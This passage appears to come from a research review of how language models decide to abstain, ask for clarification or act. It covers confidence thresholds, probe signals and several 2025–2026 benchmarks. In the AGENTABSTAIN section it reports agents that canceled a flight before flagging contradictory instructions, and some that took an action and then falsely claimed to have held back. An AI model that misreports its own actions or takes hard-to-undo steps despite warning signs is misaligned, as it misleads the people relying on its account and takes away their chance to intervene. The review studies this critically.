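The fourth phase of the abstention study gave better results for large models. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and its earlier confidence and the threshold had about equal influence on its decisions. But it didn't follow the rule exactly. At 80% confidence, it should have answered at every threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

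In RiskEval, the model has to turn the penalty λ into a confidence threshold, estimate its own confidence and compare the two. Stating the threshold in the prompt removes the first step. The threshold prompt also told models to silently rate their chance of being right before deciding, and it described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which may have made abstaining more attractive. The models and questions also differed.

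Even with a threshold, the prompt's wording mattered. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show only that it can follow a threshold with a favorable prompt.

Moon's results make it unlikely that converting the penalty is the only difficulty, at least for small models. In one test, the prompt gave a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means that the model's choices did not change with the threshold and 1 means that they changed exactly as the rule requires, the average score was 0.037. Better confidence reports would not have helped these models,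 because they barely used the threshold even when they were given the correct probability.

Larger models seem able to do more of this. Moon describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty rose. The models also made better choices when the researchers posed the decision separately or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Larger models may therefore be able to do each step but often fail to combine the steps without help.

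Researchers could test this by giving a model the same questions with the rule stated either as a penalty for wrong answers or as the equivalent confidence threshold. A penalty of 3, for example, is equivalent to a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 to a threshold of 90%. If the model's decisions changed with the threshold but not with the penalty, the problem would be in converting penalties into thresholds. If they changed with neither, the decisions would not depend on the stated rule.

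A program outside the model can apply the threshold, which guarantees that the system answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. This method still depends on good confidence scores. Moon adjusted models' P(True) scores using graded trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to a dataset about less popular subjects. At a threshold of 75%, thresholding the adjusted scores did worse than offering "I abstain" as an option in the prompt.

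### Signals that don't reach the decision

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, found that the wording of a prompt can determine whether an internal signal affects a model's decision. They made pairs of short videos of simulated physical events, such as balls falling through pegs. One video in each pair showed how the event ended. In the other, a wall hid the outcome or the video stopped too early to predict it, so a model asked about the outcome should have abstained.

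Of 16 models, most abstained on fewer than 40% of the unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt. When the prompt allowed the reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate on these questions rose from 30% to 83%, and it wrongly abstained on only 4.2% of the answerable ones. In three open models, probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. They worked about as well when the only unanswerable questions included were those the model had answered anyway.

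The researchers then added the direction for "unanswerable" to the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B while it watched answerable videos. This raised its abstention rate only from 0% to 1% under the ordinary prompt, but from 11% to 54% under the prompt that allowed "I don't know". The signal was present under both prompts, but it could induce abstention only when the prompt permitted it. In a Gemma model, the ordinary prompt weakened the effect without removing it, and in LLaVA-Video the prompt made no clear difference. Whether a model's abstention appears to depend on this signal can therefore vary with the prompt.

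Models don't always abstain when a prompt allows it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of these problems. Some invented the missing information, and others kept reconsidering the problem until they reached the output limit. By the end of the reasoning, probes could usually distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy.

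The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had kept going over the same reasoning, it said "I don't know" at one or more of these points. A model interrupted many times has many chances to say this, which weakens the evidence. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which told the models that it was. Still, their remedy provides some evidence. It detects signs that the model has recognized the flaw and then encourages it to abstain. This raised abstention for the largest model from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1.5 percentage points. In at least some of the failures, therefore, the model seems to recognize the flaw but not act on it.

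In both studies, the signal is about whether the question can be answered from the information given. A model could detect that a problem is missing a number and still be unable to detect that it has misremembered Australia's capital.

### When a model should ask

When a model can ask for clarification, its decision should depend on more than how likely it is to be right. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists four other factors: what it would take to get more information, whether that information would resolve the uncertainty, whether the action can be undone, and what happens if the action is wrong.

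A small extension of the RiskEval rule shows why confidence alone isn't enough to decide between abstaining and asking. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and abstaining scores 0. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better than answering. If asking the user a question deducts 0.2 points but would raise the chance of being right to 95%, asking has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model should ask. But if the model is unsure of the capital of Australia and the user doesn't know it either, asking gains nothing, and the model should abstain even though its confidence is the same 60%.

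Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models ask for clarification when a question has several possible meanings. They used 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. They asked ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, to answer each question and, separately, to say whether it was ambiguous.

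When asked directly, most models recognized more than 60% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When given the questions to answer, they nearly always answered without comment. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when they were given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect the ambiguity but don't show it. However, many of the models also labeled clear questions ambiguous, and several did so more than half the time when given no passages. Suppose a model labels 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones ambiguous. It would flag about 403 ambiguous questions and 255 clear ones, so 61% of the flagged questions would be ambiguous, compared with 57.5% if questions were picked at random. If the model asked for clarification every time it flagged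 a question, it would often ask about clear ones, which would annoy users and yield little information.

These models may therefore fail to ask for clarification because their signal of ambiguity is poor, as well as because they don't act on it. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly identifying roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. The task also asked for an answer, which may have discouraged models from asking questions. A fairer test would offer clarification as an explicit option, apply a small penalty for using it, and check whether the model asks more often about the questions it has separately judged ambiguous.

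*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested newer models on a task in which asking is natural. A person describes a puzzle piece, and the model has to find it among 24 similar ones. The researchers separately asked the models how likely each piece was to be the right one. As the descriptions went from very precise to vague, the models' uncertainty rose from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16, and their error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Yet GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of turns, and GPT-5 on only 16.7%.

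Here, the reported uncertainty clearly changed with the vagueness of the description, so the low rate of asking is better evidence of a gap between the report and the decision. But when the researchers added pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and the reported uncertainty hardly changed.

The study also shows that acting on such reports helps only if they are good enough. In an experiment with 210 people, participants who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and expressed doubt about moves they knew to be wrong, participants accepted only 36%. But when the model's own reported uncertainty determined which moves carried the doubt, the warnings were often misplaced and could do more harm than good.

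### Agents that can act before they stop

An agent may discover a reason to stop only after it has started a task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use software tools. One task in each pair is safe to complete. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail or contradictory records, that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can score at most 25%.

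The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but held back on 59.1% of those they should have refused. They held back about as often on tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as on requests for information alone, so they apparently took little account of whether a mistake could be undone.

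When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory instructions, seven of the models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back, which is worse than an ordinary mistake for someone relying on the agent's account of itself.

In the tasks where the problem appeared only after the agent had started, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned information that should have stopped the agent. The benchmark included no confidence reports or measurements of hidden states, so its results don't show whether the agents failed to recognize the problem or recognized it and carried on. Researchers could ask a copy of the agent, just before the action, how likely the action is to be a mistake. If the copy gave a high probability and the original agent went ahead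 anyway, the error would be in the decision rather than in recognizing the problem.

### Whether training the report would change the decision

The arrangements also predict the effect of training a model to report its confidence more accurately. Training the decision itself is a different intervention, and its results so far are mixed. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-14B when to answer trivia questions and when to say it didn't know. None of the changes they tested brought consistent gains.

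They had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers. A program then showed an answer only if the judge's estimate of the chance that it was right was above the threshold. Compared with a filter based on the original model's P(True) scores, this raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The judge was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning used only 504, so the comparison between those two methods isn't even. On a second set of questions, the new system still scored below one that always abstained.

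Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to make different decisions at different thresholds, but the model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't been trained on. It also stopped abstaining when the prompt had one extra line. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon had specified in advance. Training a model to make these decisions can apparently tie them to particular prompts, just as training it to report its uncertainty can teach it which numbers usually go with which questions.

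To find out whether better reports lead to better decisions, researchers could train only the confidence number a model reports and keep its answers fixed. They would test the model's decisions before and after training, both with and without having it write a confidence number first.

Suppose that before training, a model abstains on 200 of 1,000 questions, 100 of which it would have answered wrongly. After training, it still abstains on 200, but it would have answered 150 of them wrongly. The number of abstentions must stay the same because a model that simply became more cautious would also avoid more errors. If the improvement appeared only when the model wrote its confidence first, the decision would depend on the written report. If it appeared with or without the written confidence, the training would probably have changed an internal evaluation that the decision also uses. If the reports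 clearly improved but the decisions didn't in either case, the two would be disconnected. Training a second model on shuffled confidence targets would show whether the training had changed the decisions for some other reason.
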